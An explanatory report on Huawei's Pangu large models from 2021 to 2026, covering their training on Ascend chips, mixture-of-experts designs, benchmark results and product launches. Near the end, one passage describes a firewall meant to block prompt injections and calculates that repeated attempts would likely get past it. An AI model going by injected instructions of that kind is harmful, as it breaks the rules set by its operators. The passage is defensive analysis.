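# Huawei's Pangu large models, from PanGu-α (2021) to Pangu 5.5 (2025)

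## What Pangu is and who was involved

Since 2021, Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and phones, has used the name Pangu for a family of large AI models. The name comes from the first being and creator of the world in Chinese mythology. The family includes language models like those behind ChatGPT, and models that inspect images, forecast the weather or predict how a blast furnace will behave. Huawei has built the models mostly on its own chips and sold them mainly to companies and public bodies.

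Huawei Cloud, which sells Huawei's computing and AI services, sorts the Pangu family into five groups on its product page, *Pangu Large Models*. The language models write and summarise text. The vision models analyse pictures and video, and Huawei offers them to city governments for spotting litter or badly parked bicycles on camera feeds. The multimodal models handle text and pictures together and can generate video. The prediction models use tables and machine logs, and one advertised use is finding the most profitable mix of coals that still yields good coke. The scientific models cover fields such as meteorology and materials, and the best known of them, Pangu-Weather, forecasts typhoon tracks up to seven days ahead.

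Pangu therefore has no single size. In a July 2023 press release, *Shaping the Future beyond Chatbots*, Huawei called Pangu 3.0 "a system of pre-trained models" meant to be adapted to particular industries. Pangu is not itself a chatbot, but Huawei has used it inside one. In August 2023, the company built Pangu 3.0 into its phone operating system, HarmonyOS 4, where it supported the voice assistant Xiaoyi.

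### Basic terms

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. People usually measure its size by the number of its parameters, the adjustable values inside the function. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021), the first Pangu research paper, described three versions of one model, with 2.6 billion, 13.1 billion and 207 billion parameters.

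The PanGu-α team collected about 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text, or roughly 250 billion tokens, the words or pieces of words that models process.

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building such a model. The model works through a huge body of general text, and at each position the training software compares its prediction with the token that really came next, then nudges the parameters to make that token more probable. Zeng and colleagues wrote the goal as making this sum as large as possible:

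$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}; \theta)$$

Here $x_n$ is the token at position $n$, the tokens before it are the context, and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. The sum is zero if the model gives every true token a probability of 1, and negative otherwise.

After pre-training, a developer can train the model further on a smaller, more specialised set of data, which is called fine-tuning. Huawei based its business case on this sequence from the start. A mining company, for example, could train a general Pangu model on mining data to produce an industry model, rather than build one from nothing.

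A dense model uses every parameter to process each token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model instead divides many of its parameters into groups called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few experts for each token. For example, a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters might use 2 billion for every token and split the rest into eight experts of 1 billion each. When it processes the words "furnace cooled", the router might choose experts 2 and 5 for "furnace" and experts 5 and 8 for "cooled". The model then uses 4 billion of its 10 billion parameters for each word: the shared 2 billion plus two experts.

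openPangu-2.0-Pro, which Huawei released in 2026, has 505 billion parameters but uses about 18 billion of them, or under 4 percent, for each token. All 505 billion must still be held in memory, so a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model reduces computation but not memory use. Comparing its parameter count with a dense model's can mislead, because a dense model uses all its parameters for every token.

### The organisations

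Huawei Cloud launched the Pangu line in 2021 and sold it to customers. Huawei Cloud was then China's second-largest cloud provider, with 17.4 percent of the market to Alibaba's 40 percent, according to figures from the research firm Canalys reported in Global Times' *Huawei launches six new products to bolster growth in cloud sector* (2021).

Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research laboratory, wrote most of the papers on Pangu language models. When Huawei Cloud announced Pangu 5.5 in June 2025, the laboratory's director, Wang Yunhe, presented the technical architecture (Huawei Cloud, 2025).

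The MindSpore team belongs to another part of the company, the Central Software Institute. MindSpore is Huawei's software framework for training AI models, comparable to PyTorch, which most Western laboratories use. Among other things, it splits the training of one model across thousands of chips.

Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which is not part of Huawei, helped build PanGu-α, as did researchers from Peking University. The training ran on the laboratory's computing cluster, Pengcheng Cloud Brain II. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe the laboratory as government-sponsored and date it to March 2018.

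Huawei's device business, which makes phones and the HarmonyOS operating system, was for years mainly a user of Pangu. Shortly before China's National Day holiday in October 2025, Huawei put the chairman of the device business, Richard Yu (Yu Chengdong), in charge of the models. The journalist 黄 reported in *余承东开始反思盘古大模型了* that Yu disclosed this at the company's developer conference in June 2026. Yu had introduced the first Pangu models in 2021, when he was chief executive of Huawei Cloud.

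### Ascend chips and US export controls

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI chips. Like the graphics processors that most AI developers use, which are made by the American company Nvidia, Ascend chips perform very large numbers of multiplications in parallel. Zeng and colleagues trained PanGu-α on 2,048 Ascend 910 chips.

The choice of chip matters because Huawei cannot freely buy American ones. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List, which lists foreign organisations that suppliers may not sell American technology to without a licence. In 2020 the department extended the restriction to chips that factories outside the United States make for Huawei with American tools. This affected Huawei's Ascend chips, which the company designed but relied on outside factories to produce. From October 2022 the US government also restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips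 to all of China.

Chinese newspapers already connected the first Pangu launch with this pressure. Global Times described Huawei's push into cloud services as a response to sanctions that had forced it away from American chips and towards software. 中国证券报 (2021), the China Securities Journal, reported that Huawei hoped better software would lower its need for chips. Pangu was an odd fit for that hope, since training large models requires many chips.

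Huawei also trained Pangu on Ascend to show that its chips could train large models. *盘古α* (2021), by the developers of the MindSpore framework, presented PanGu-α as the first language model in the 200-billion-parameter class built entirely with Chinese chips and software. Such models were rare at the time. Ding and Xiao examined 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022 and found only three whose developers explicitly said they had trained them without Nvidia's processors. Huawei still had this motive in 2026, when it described its downloadable models as a reference for how to use Ascend well, according to 凤凰网科技's *余承东说到做到* (2026), a report by the technology desk of the Chinese news site Ifeng.

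Ascend has also limited what Huawei could build. At the June 2026 conference, Yu said the new flagship had only 505 billion parameters because most Ascend computing power went to other Chinese companies and Huawei kept very little for itself. The technology site IT Home (IT之家) reported his explanation in *华为余承东发布开源盘古2.0模型，月底陆续开源7大组件* (2026). In 黄's account, Yu also said Huawei did not have enough chips to train a trillion-parameter model.

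This sounds strange because Huawei had trained a model of 1.085 trillion parameters, PanGu-Σ, in 2023. The amount of training text probably explains most of the difference. PanGu-Σ was trained on 329 billion tokens and openPangu-2.0-Pro on about 34 trillion, roughly a hundred times as many. For a given design, the computation needed for training grows with both the number of tokens and the number of parameters in use, so training a trillion-parameter model on the amount of text used in 2026 would be a far larger undertaking than training PanGu-Σ was.

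### When Pangu began

Pangu started before July 2021, although one version of the online encyclopedia entry *Huawei PanGu* gives that month as the launch date and others give July 2023.

Huawei (2021) announced the "Pangu series large models" in a press release of 25 April 2021, as one of six new products at its developer conference in Shenzhen. The release listed four groups of models: language, vision, multimodal and scientific computing. A fifth group, prediction, was added later. Global Times reported the launch the same day. On 26 April, the team from Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and Peking University released PanGu-α.

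On 25 April Huawei Cloud introduced the Pangu product line, including a language model it described as the first Chinese one in the 100-billion-parameter class. The next day the joint team presented a separate research model twice that size and began to publish its code. The name has therefore referred to both a product line and a research model almost from the start.

The later dates probably come from writers mistaking later events for Pangu's first release. Huawei showed Pangu at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 8 July 2021, and *Huawei Cloud ultra-large-scale pre-training model launched at the WAIC 2021*, an article on the fan news site Huawei Central, described that as the official launch. The July 2023 date matches the release of Pangu 3.0 on 7 July, which Huawei Cloud's *HDC.Cloud 2023 was Held* (2023) confirms.

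The table gives the main releases. For research models, the date is that of the paper.

| Date | Release | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2021 | Pangu, first launch | Huawei Cloud product line in four groups |
| 26 April 2021 | PanGu-α | Dense Chinese language model, up to 207 billion parameters |
| November 2022 | Pangu-Weather | Weather forecasting model |
| March 2023 | PanGu-Σ | Language model with experts, 1.085 trillion parameters |
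| 7 July 2023 | Pangu 3.0 | Conference release built around industry models |
| December 2023 | PanGu-π | Research on the design of language models |
| 21 June 2024 | Pangu 5.0 | Conference release in four size classes |
| April 2025 | Pangu Ultra | Dense language model, 135 billion parameters |
| May 2025 | Pangu Ultra MoE and Pangu Pro MoE | MoE language models, 718 billion and 72 billion parameters |
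| 20 June 2025 | Pangu 5.5 | Conference release across all five groups, with a 718-billion-parameter MoE language model |
| 30 June 2025 | First openPangu models | Downloadable models of 7 billion (dense) and 72 billion parameters (MoE) |
| Since June 2026 | openPangu 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.0 launched on 12 June 2026; openPangu-2.1-Pro on Huawei Cloud from 15 November 2026 |

### Three sets of names

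Huawei has named Pangu models in three ways, and the numbers in one do not continue those in another.

The Greek letters α, Σ and π mark research models. They do not follow alphabetical order, and each belongs to a particular model or design described in a paper. PanGu-α has a second name, Pengcheng-PanGu, after the Shenzhen laboratory. 曾, 苏 and colleagues (2022), several of whom had also signed the original paper, used that name in *鹏程·盘古*. By 2025 the researchers had replaced the Greek letters with words such as Ultra and Pro.

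The plain version numbers 3.0, 5.0 and 5.5 each refer to a whole range of models that Huawei Cloud announced together at the Huawei Developer Conference. Pangu 5.5, for example, includes a vision model with 30 billion parameters and a language model with 718 billion, so the 718 billion figure applies only to the language model.

openPangu is Huawei's brand for models whose weights, the trained values of the parameters, anyone can download. It has its own count. openPangu 2.0 came out in June 2026, a year after Pangu 5.5, although its number suggests a much older model. Huawei released it in pieces. The weights of the smaller version, Flash, followed on 30 June, and those of the larger version, Pro, on 31 July. In September the company added the code for training, as TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) reported. openPangu-2.1-Pro went live on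 Huawei Cloud on 15 November, with improvements aimed at coding and at software agents, according to 每日经济新闻's *开源盘古模型openPangu-2.1-Pro正式上线华为云* (2026), a notice in the National Business Daily. The words for size do not carry over either: openPangu-2.0-Pro is about seven times as large as the Pangu Pro MoE of 2025.

Huawei at first kept its commercial Pangu brand alongside the open one. In a September 2025 Huawei Cloud release, its chief executive, Zhang Ping'an, said that Huawei was developing a closed-source Pangu as well as openPangu. It is less clear how much of the closed line is still on sale. In early November 2026, some reports said that Huawei Cloud had stopped selling Pangu altogether. *华为云即将于本月中旬更新上线盘古模型开源版本* (2026), a news item from the business outlet Yicai (第一财经), called this a misreading, but the upcoming update it cited was openPangu-2.1-Pro, which belongs to the open line.

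## What Huawei's research papers report

Huawei's researchers first studied how large a language model they could train on Ascend chips. By 2025 they were mostly studying how to keep most of the chips' capacity in use while training and running models.

### PanGu-α

Zeng and colleagues gathered nearly 80 terabytes of raw text for PanGu-α in 2021 and kept 1.1 terabytes. Much of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team's software discarded pages with fewer than 150 characters or less than 60 percent Chinese characters, along with advertisements, spam and near-duplicates. To compare cleaning rules, they trained a small model on samples of the cleaned text and kept the rules that gave the best predictions. The final collection held about 715 gigabytes of web pages and 299 gigabytes of e-books, plus news, encyclopedias and public datasets.

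The model is a Transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most later language models. Its layers use a mechanism called attention: at each position, the model compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector for every token so far, then draws most on the tokens that match best. Normally the query comes from the text itself. PanGu-α has one extra layer at the top, the query layer, in which the query comes from the position of the token to be predicted:

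$$a_h = p_n W_h^q W_h^{k\top} H_L^\top$$

Here $p_n$ is a learned vector for the next position, $H_L$ is the output of the layers below, the two $W$ matrices are learned, and $a_h$ holds the match scores. To predict the eleventh token, for example, the layer scores the first ten by their relevance to position 11. PanGu-Σ kept this layer, but by 2025 Huawei had moved to a design close to Meta's Llama 3.

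The largest version needed about 750 gigabytes just to store and several times more to train, while an AI chip of the time had 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory. The team therefore combined five methods:

- Data parallelism runs several copies of the model on different text and combines their updates.
- Operator-level parallelism cuts a single large matrix multiplication into slices for different chips.
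- Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips, so that text passes along them as on an assembly line.
- Optimizer parallelism divides up the extra numbers that training keeps for each parameter, which every copy would otherwise store.
- Rematerialization deletes intermediate results and computes them again when needed, which saves memory but costs time.

For the 207-billion-parameter model, the team divided 64 layers into 16 pipeline stages, cut the matrices into 8 slices and ran 16 copies, using all 2,048 chips (16 × 8 × 16). Partway through training, the team moved to 1,024 chips to free the rest for other experiments.

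### How much text PanGu-α saw

The team counted training tokens as steps × batch size × 1,024, where the batch size is the number of text sequences per step and 1,024 is the length of each sequence. Its published settings give these totals:

| Model | Steps × batch size | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion | 70,000 × 512 | 36.7 billion |
| 13.1 billion | 84,000 × 1,024 | 88.1 billion |
| 207 billion | 130,000 × 2,048, then 130,000 × 1,024 | 408.9 billion |

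The last total may be about ten times too high. Ding and Xiao, citing the same paper, wrote that Huawei stopped training the largest model after 40 billion tokens, having used 796 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day at a million billion operations per second. *Yuan 1.0* (2021), a paper on a rival model from the Chinese company Inspur, gives almost the same figure, 796.3, so both figures may come from the same source.

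The lower figures, 796 petaflop/s-days and 40 billion tokens, are consistent with each other. With rematerialization, training takes roughly eight operations per parameter per token, so 796 petaflop/s-days would cover about 42 billion tokens. A run of 409 billion tokens would have taken about twice the computation that *Yuan 1.0* lists for GPT-3. However, according to PanGu-α's data table, training covered 85 percent of a 176-billion-token web collection, which is impossible in a 40-billion-token run. The published settings may describe the planned run, while 40 billion is the number of tokens the team actually trained on.

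Zeng and colleagues called the models "still under-trained" because their prediction errors were still falling when training ended. If the lower count is right, the largest model was trained on less than half as much text as the 13-billion-parameter version.

### What PanGu-α could do

On held-out web text, the three models reached perplexities of 19.33, 17.69 and 15.59, from smallest to largest. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The improvement from the middle model to the largest is hard to attribute to size alone, because the test text came from Common Crawl, which made up about 63 percent of the largest model's training mix but only 10 percent of the mix for the other two.

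Zeng and colleagues also compared the 2.6-billion-parameter version with CPM, a Chinese model of the same size from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The 16 Chinese tasks included reading comprehension and filling in missing words. When the models saw a few worked examples first, PanGu-α did better on 14 tasks. It led by about 6 points on average on tasks that required a written answer, but did slightly worse at sorting news headlines and app descriptions into categories. The 13-billion-parameter version scored about 3 points higher on average than the 2.6-billion one.

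The paper's benchmark tables stop at the 13-billion-parameter model. For the 207-billion model, which made PanGu-α notable, the paper presents samples of poems, summaries, dialogue and fiction, and rates roughly 90 percent of the model's output in such genres acceptable. Later researchers compared their models with the 13-billion version. The PanGu-α reading-comprehension scores in *Yuan 1.0*, for instance, match those of the 13-billion model.

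### PanGu-Σ: a trillion parameters on 512 chips

*PanGu-Σ* (Ren et al., 2023) reports training a model with 1.085 trillion parameters on 512 Ascend 910 chips in about 100 days. The model has about five times as many parameters as PanGu-α and was trained on a quarter as many chips.

The team built PanGu-Σ from the 13-billion-parameter PanGu-α, keeping its 40 layers and starting from its trained parameters. In each of the top eight layers, they replaced the feed-forward network with 640 experts, each of which began as a copy of that network. The experts contain nearly all of the model's trillion parameters, but each token uses only one expert in each of those layers, so the computation per token stayed close to that of the 13-billion-parameter model.

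Most mixture-of-experts models learn which experts to use. PanGu-Σ instead uses "random routed experts". The type of text, such as Chinese, English or computer code, determines a group of experts. A fixed table, filled at random before training, then assigns each token in the vocabulary to one expert in that group. In Chinese text, the token for "furnace" might always go to expert 7 in one layer and expert 2 in the next, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

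This removes the router and its computation and spreads the vocabulary evenly over the experts. Huawei could also extract the experts for one field and deploy them as a much smaller model, which suited its plan to sell industry models. However, the choice of expert cannot depend on context. Each expert also received little training data, about half a billion tokens on average, because 329 billion tokens were spread over 640 experts.

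Memory was the other obstacle. Ren and colleagues estimated that training a trillion-parameter model would take more than 32 terabytes of memory, which would require over 1,000 chips. They kept the optimizer's data in the ordinary memory of the host computers instead, but moving every parameter back and forth made training very slow. They solved this by separating storage from computation. All experts stayed in storage, and at each step the system copied over and updated only the experts that the current text used.

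This raised the speed 6.3 times, to 69,905 tokens per second. At that rate, 329 billion tokens would take about 54 days, so over the full 100 days the cluster averaged a little more than half its quoted speed.

Without task-specific training, PanGu-Σ averaged 64.6 on 16 Chinese datasets, compared with 60.7 for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, Baidu's 260-billion-parameter model, and 48.6 for the 13-billion-parameter PanGu-α. It is unclear how much of the gain came from PanGu-Σ's trillion parameters, because it had also trained on much more text than PanGu-α.

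### Pangu-Weather and PanGu-π

Pangu-Weather shares little with the language models except its name. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes how it was trained on 39 years of global weather data. The network treats height as a third dimension instead of dividing the atmosphere into a stack of flat maps. It beat the best conventional forecasting system on every variable tested, measured against reanalysis data, which are reconstructions of past weather. A 2026 review, *AI for atmosphere–ocean sciences*, reports that its errors on key variables are about 10 percent lower than those of the European weather centre's system. According to *ArchesWeatherGen* (2026), several AI models now outperform that system on many measures with a tiny fraction of the computing power, so Pangu-Weather remains important mainly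 as an early demonstration that AI could compete with conventional forecasting.

*PanGu-π* (2023) focuses on the design of language models rather than their size. It reports that standard designs suffer from "feature collapse", in which the internal representations of different tokens become too alike. The PanGu-π design adds a richer activation function (the step that lets a network compute more than weighted sums) and extra connections that bypass the attention step. The 7-billion-parameter version performed about as well as comparable models and ran roughly 10 percent faster.

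### Pangu Ultra: keeping 8,192 chips busy

*Pangu Ultra* (2025) presents a dense model with 135 billion parameters. Huawei used 8,192 Ascend chips to train it on 13.2 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as for PanGu-Σ.

With 94 layers, the model risked sudden jumps in its prediction error, called loss spikes, which can permanently damage a training run. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and over many layers that total can grow out of control. The team rescaled each output before adding it, starting from a factor of

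$$\gamma = \frac{c}{\sqrt{L}}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $c$ a constant. If the outputs are roughly independent, their variances add up, so $L$ outputs scaled this way have a combined variance of about $c^2$ however deep the model is. The full run had no loss spikes. In a smaller test with 13 billion parameters, the method also raised the average score on English benchmarks from 0.42 to 0.45.

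The other problem was idle time. In a pipeline, later chips wait for the first piece of work to reach them, and earlier chips finish first. With $p$ stages and $n$ pieces of work, the idle share is

$$\frac{p-1}{p-1+n}$$

Pangu Ultra had 8 stages, and each of its 128 parallel copies processed 16 sequences per step, so the chips would have stood idle about 30 percent (7/23) of the time. Huawei divided the layers on each chip into six smaller blocks and interleaved the work, which cut the idle share to 6.8 percent. Further changes brought utilization, the share of the chips' theoretical maximum speed that goes into the model's own calculations, above 52 percent.

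Huawei also changed its training software. It used MindSpore for PanGu-α and PanGu-Σ, but trained Pangu Ultra with Nvidia's Megatron framework and MindSpeed, its own software for using Megatron on Ascend. The 2025 model was therefore stronger evidence for Huawei's chips than for the all-Chinese software the company had promoted in 2021.

### Pangu Ultra MoE: choosing a design by simulation

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently, because chips must constantly exchange tokens and some experts get more work than others. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active per token. Before training it, Huawei simulated about 10,000 designs to find those that would run fastest on Ascend. The chip multiplies matrices in blocks of 16 by 16, for example, so the team favoured dimensions that are multiples of 16. The simulator predicted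 15.5 seconds for a training step that took 17.2.

Utilization rose from 18.9 percent on about 4,000 chips to 30.0 percent on about 6,000, still well below Pangu Ultra's 52 percent. The improvement came mainly from saving memory, overlapping communication with calculation and reducing delays from the host computers. Throughput rose from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens per second, enough to process a trillion tokens in about eight days.

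A common shortcut is to drop tokens when an expert is overloaded. In Huawei's tests, this dropped about 6 percent of tokens in a 20-billion-parameter model and 8 percent in the full-size model, and it worsened the smaller model's predictions. The team instead kept every token and moved experts between chips as the load changed.

### Pangu Pro MoE: the same load for every chip

*Pangu Pro MoE* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller model with the balance built into its design. The model has 72 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active per token, and Huawei trained it on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 chips.

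Each expert layer has 64 experts to choose from, and each token uses eight. An ordinary router picks the eight with the highest scores, wherever they are. If the experts sit on eight chips, one chip may hold three of the chosen experts and another none, and every chip must then wait for the busiest. Tang and colleagues measured this with an imbalance score:

$$IS(X) = \frac{\max_i T_i(X) - \min_i T_i(X)}{|X|}$$

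$T_i(X)$ is the number of expert calculations on chip $i$, and $|X|$ is the number of tokens in the batch. A batch of 16 tokens requires 128 expert calculations. If the busiest chip handles 22 and the least busy handles 10, the score is (22 − 10)/16, or 0.75. In simulations of random routing with these settings, some imbalance was almost certain.

Pangu Pro MoE uses "grouped experts" instead. The 64 experts form eight groups of eight, with one group per chip in this example, and the router picks the best expert from each group. Every chip then performs exactly 16 calculations for the 16 tokens, so the score is zero. The router has less freedom, however, because a token can use only one of its two most suitable experts if both are in the same group.

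Grouping does not guarantee balance among the eight experts within a group, so the team added a training penalty for uneven use. On general web text, each expert received close to the ideal 12.5 percent of tokens, while the busiest expert in the DeepSeek-V2 model received up to 30 percent. The Pangu experts were used less evenly on mathematics and programming tasks. In actual training, the design cut the largest differences in running time between chips by more than half, but did not achieve the perfect balance in the formula.

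Huawei also chose Pangu Pro MoE's dimensions to suit the Ascend chips that would run it for customers. With hundreds of simultaneous requests, the model produced 1,148 tokens per second per card, compared with 973 for a dense 32-billion-parameter model and 583 for a dense 72-billion-parameter model. With a single request, it was slightly slower than the 32-billion-parameter model.

### How the 2025 models scored

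The table gives Huawei's published results for its three models, with DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B for comparison. AIME is an American mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

| | Pangu Ultra | Pangu Ultra MoE | Pangu Pro MoE | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
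| Active parameters | 135 billion | 39 billion | 16 billion | 37 billion | 32 billion |
| AIME 2024 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 80.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.2 | 75.3 | 73.7 | 71.5 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.5 | 64.3 | 59.6 | 65.9 | 62.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 84.4 | 83.5 | 82.6 | 84.0 | 78.6 |

The two larger models scored about the same as DeepSeek-R1, a leading open model of early 2025. Small gaps on AIME 2024 mean little, because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Pangu Pro MoE's result is perhaps the most interesting, because the model came close to the others while using far less computation per token.

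Huawei's comparisons of models before fine-tuning are less reliable. On RACE-High, an English reading test, *Pangu Ultra* listed 97.0 for Huawei's model and 50.3 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A month later, *Pangu Pro MoE* listed 93.0 for the smaller Qwen2.5-32B. Different ways of running the test probably explain most of the gap in the earlier paper.

### Safety work in the papers

Safety takes up little space in these papers. For PanGu-α, Zeng and colleagues compiled a list of 724 sensitive words and removed web documents containing more than three of them, to exclude "harmful or sensitive" content that could mislead the model. Such a filter is crude because it can remove a news report about violence and keep a harmful text that avoids the listed words.

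Ren and colleagues ran a small safety test on a version of PanGu-Σ fine-tuned for dialogue. The model talked to itself from 50 opening prompts, and three people checked its replies for bias, toxicity and other harmful content. It scored 0.993 out of 1, no better than *PanGu-Bot* (2022), a 2.6-billion-parameter dialogue model that Huawei had built from PanGu-α and, unusually, trained on Nvidia chips. The test was also a weak check for misuse, because nobody tried to provoke a harmful answer.

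The "alignment" sections of the 2025 papers on Pangu Ultra and Pangu Pro MoE mostly concern usefulness and reasoning. About six-sevenths of Pangu Ultra's fine-tuning data consisted of reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding. In training, Huawei rewarded Pangu Pro MoE for correct answers, for responses that a judging model preferred, and for following the required format without repetition. Tang and colleagues present the preference reward as a way to judge open-ended tasks such as creative writing, though it could also discourage some harmful answers.

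The results tables for the three 2025 models include no tests for harmful answers or resistance to misuse. *Pangu Ultra MoE* suggests healthcare uses based on the model's scores of 87.1 and 80.8 percent on two sets of medical exam questions. These questions measure medical knowledge but don't test whether a model gives patients safe advice.

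## What Huawei announced at its developer conferences

Huawei used its developer conferences to present Pangu to customers, whereas it wrote its papers for other researchers. The speeches show which products Huawei offered and whom it hoped to sell them to. Because Huawei picked the examples and rarely gave the measurements behind them, the speeches cannot establish how much customers used Pangu or how it compared with rival models.

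### April 2021: one of six cloud products

Huawei first launched Pangu as one of six products. The other five were a service for running packaged applications, a programming assistant, a database, a tool for analysing data that several owners want to keep private, and basic software for different types of processor.

In the announcement, which appears in Pipeline's *Huawei Supercharges the Cloud* (2021), Huawei argued that AI development was still rudimentary. It proposed to fix this with a pre-trained model that a company could adapt to many tasks using only a few examples of its own.

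Huawei also emphasized the models' size, calling the language model the world's largest for Chinese and the vision model the largest in the industry. It reported that the language model ranked first on CLUE, a set of Chinese comprehension and classification tests. AI Business' *Huawei has created the world's largest Chinese language model* pointed out that Google already had a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, though that was a mixture of experts, which is hard to compare with a dense model. The article also treated Huawei Cloud's language model and PanGu-α as the same model, an easy mistake because they came out a day apart.

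### July 2023: Pangu 3.0 and industry before chatbots

Pangu 3.0 came seven months after ChatGPT, when other Chinese companies were hurrying to release chatbots. Zhang Ping'an, the chief executive of Huawei Cloud, told the conference that Pangu was for reshaping industries, not "writing poems". The PanGu-α team had earlier included poems among the samples it used to demonstrate its largest model. Individuals could not use Pangu 3.0, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils updated AI large model* (2023).

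Huawei called the design "5+N+X", after its three layers. UG Standard (2023) carried the details:

- Five general models, one for each group in the Pangu family, came in sizes of 10, 38, 71 and 100 billion parameters.
- An open-ended number of industry models (N) covered fields such as government, finance, manufacturing, mining and weather.
- Task models (X) did one job each, such as spotting foreign objects on a conveyor belt or predicting a typhoon's path.

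A coal company could buy the ready-made conveyor-belt detector or, if its mine was unusual, train the mining model further on its own footage. Customers could run Pangu on Huawei's public cloud, in a reserved part of it, or partly on their own premises, which mattered to public bodies and banks with confidential data.

Huawei said its railway model could recognise more than 430 types of fault and filter out the 95 percent of inspection photographs that showed none, leaving inspectors to check the remaining 5 percent. But Huawei did not say how often the model discarded a photograph that did show a fault, which matters more for safety than the labour saved.

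Mining was the main commercial example. Huawei said eight Chinese coal mines already used the model, and on 18 July it launched the product with Shandong Energy and Yunding Technology. The partners called it the first commercial large AI model for the energy sector (PR Newswire, *Shandong Energy and Huawei Launch World's First Commercial Large AI Model*, 2023).

Starting with industry made sense because mines and railways have data that chatbot companies lack, and they can measure whether a model saves money. The journalist 黄 considered the strategy reasonable for its time, but wrote that competition shifted after 2023 towards general ability and winning over outside developers. Pangu never became well known to the general public.

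### June 2024: Pangu 5.0 and a range of sizes

Huawei appears never to have announced a Pangu 4.0. Some Chinese companies avoid the number four because it sounds like the word for death, but Huawei had used it for HarmonyOS 4 less than a year before Pangu 5.0.

Pangu 5.0 came in four series, which Huawei Central's *Huawei Cloud unveils Pangu Large Model 5.0* (2024) listed as follows:

| Series | Parameters | Intended use |
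|---|---|---|
| E | About 1 billion | Phones, tablets and PCs |
| P | About 10 billion | Fast, cheap responses |
| U | 135 billion and 230 billion | Complex tasks, and a base for other models |
| S | About a trillion | Work that spans several fields or tasks |

In a September 2024 release, Huawei Cloud told customers to "abandon the misconception that larger models are better". This was a change from 2021, when Huawei advertised Pangu as the largest of its kind. The advice was practical because customers pay for computation on every request and a small model is often good enough.

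Pangu 5.0 also handled more kinds of data, including video, radar, infrared and satellite images. Developers could generate artificial footage of the same road at night or in rain and use it to train a self-driving system, instead of waiting for a test car to meet those conditions. According to Gasgoo's *Huawei launches Pangu large model 5.0 at HDC 2024* (2024), Huawei expected car designers to use the model to turn sketches and spoken instructions into 3D models, which would shorten a process that normally takes one to two years.

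The small E models brought Pangu closer to consumers. Huawei built Pangu 5.0 into a new version of Xiaoyi, the HarmonyOS assistant, which the company calls Celia outside China. The assistant could plan a trip around the weather, for example, and adapt to the user's habits.

### June 2025: Pangu 5.5

With Pangu 5.5, Huawei upgraded all five types of general model. The new language model had 718 billion parameters and 256 experts. Huawei also announced versions for medicine, finance, government, manufacturing and cars that reasoned step by step before answering. The vision model grew to 30 billion parameters, and Huawei added a "world model" to the multimodal group to generate simulated environments for training cars and robots. The prediction model could now combine tables, machine logs and images. In science, Huawei mostly presented new uses, such as local weather forecasts in Shenzhen and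 Chongqing.

*华为发布盘古大模型5.5,技术突破加速人工智能重塑产业* (赵, 2025) reported Huawei's claim that the language model was in the industry's "first tier" for reasoning and using software tools. The test scores of Pangu Ultra MoE, which has the same number of parameters, give this claim some support. They roughly matched those of DeepSeek-R1, but that model was by then five months old.

Huawei also used the launch to promote a cloud computing service built from units of 384 linked Ascend chips. Huawei Cloud said each chip could run one expert of a mixture-of-experts model.

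Huawei also announced a security product, a "model application firewall" that checks requests before they reach a model. Huawei said it caught more than 95 percent of prompt injections, which are instructions written to make a model ignore its rules. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 64 percent.

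### How fast and slow thinking works

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. This "slow thinking" helps with hard problems but wastes computation on easy ones. Huawei said Pangu 5.5 could switch automatically between slow and fast thinking, and that this made the model eight times as efficient to run.

*Pangu Embedded* (2025) explains the method, using a model with 7 billion parameters. Huawei's team first trained the model to think slowly. It then added examples of short, direct answers but kept training on the slow ones, so that the model would not lose the harder skill. Users could select either mode with an instruction at the start of the prompt. When the team mixed both kinds of example without this sequence, the slow-mode score on the AIME mathematics test was 70.2 instead of 81.9.

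To make the choice automatic, the team had a language model rate mathematics problems from 1 to 5 on the amount of calculation and on the number of reasoning steps. A problem that scored 2 or less on both counted as easy. A question about the price of three pencils might score 1 on both. A geometry puzzle with simple arithmetic but many steps might score 2 for calculation and 4 for reasoning, so it would count as hard.

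The team then collected about 300,000 short correct answers to easy problems and 300,000 long ones to hard problems. Each long answer included a special marker that opened a block of reasoning. After fine-tuning on both sets, the model produced the marker for questions that resembled the hard ones and left it out for the rest. The choice is part of predicting the next token, so there is no separate switch.

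The team tested the result on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on the harder MATH500:

| | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without automatic choice | 95.98% | 92.4% |
| Accuracy with automatic choice | 95.39% | 92.2% |
| Average tokens without automatic choice | 2,721 | 3,066 |
| Average tokens with automatic choice | 325 | 2,725 |

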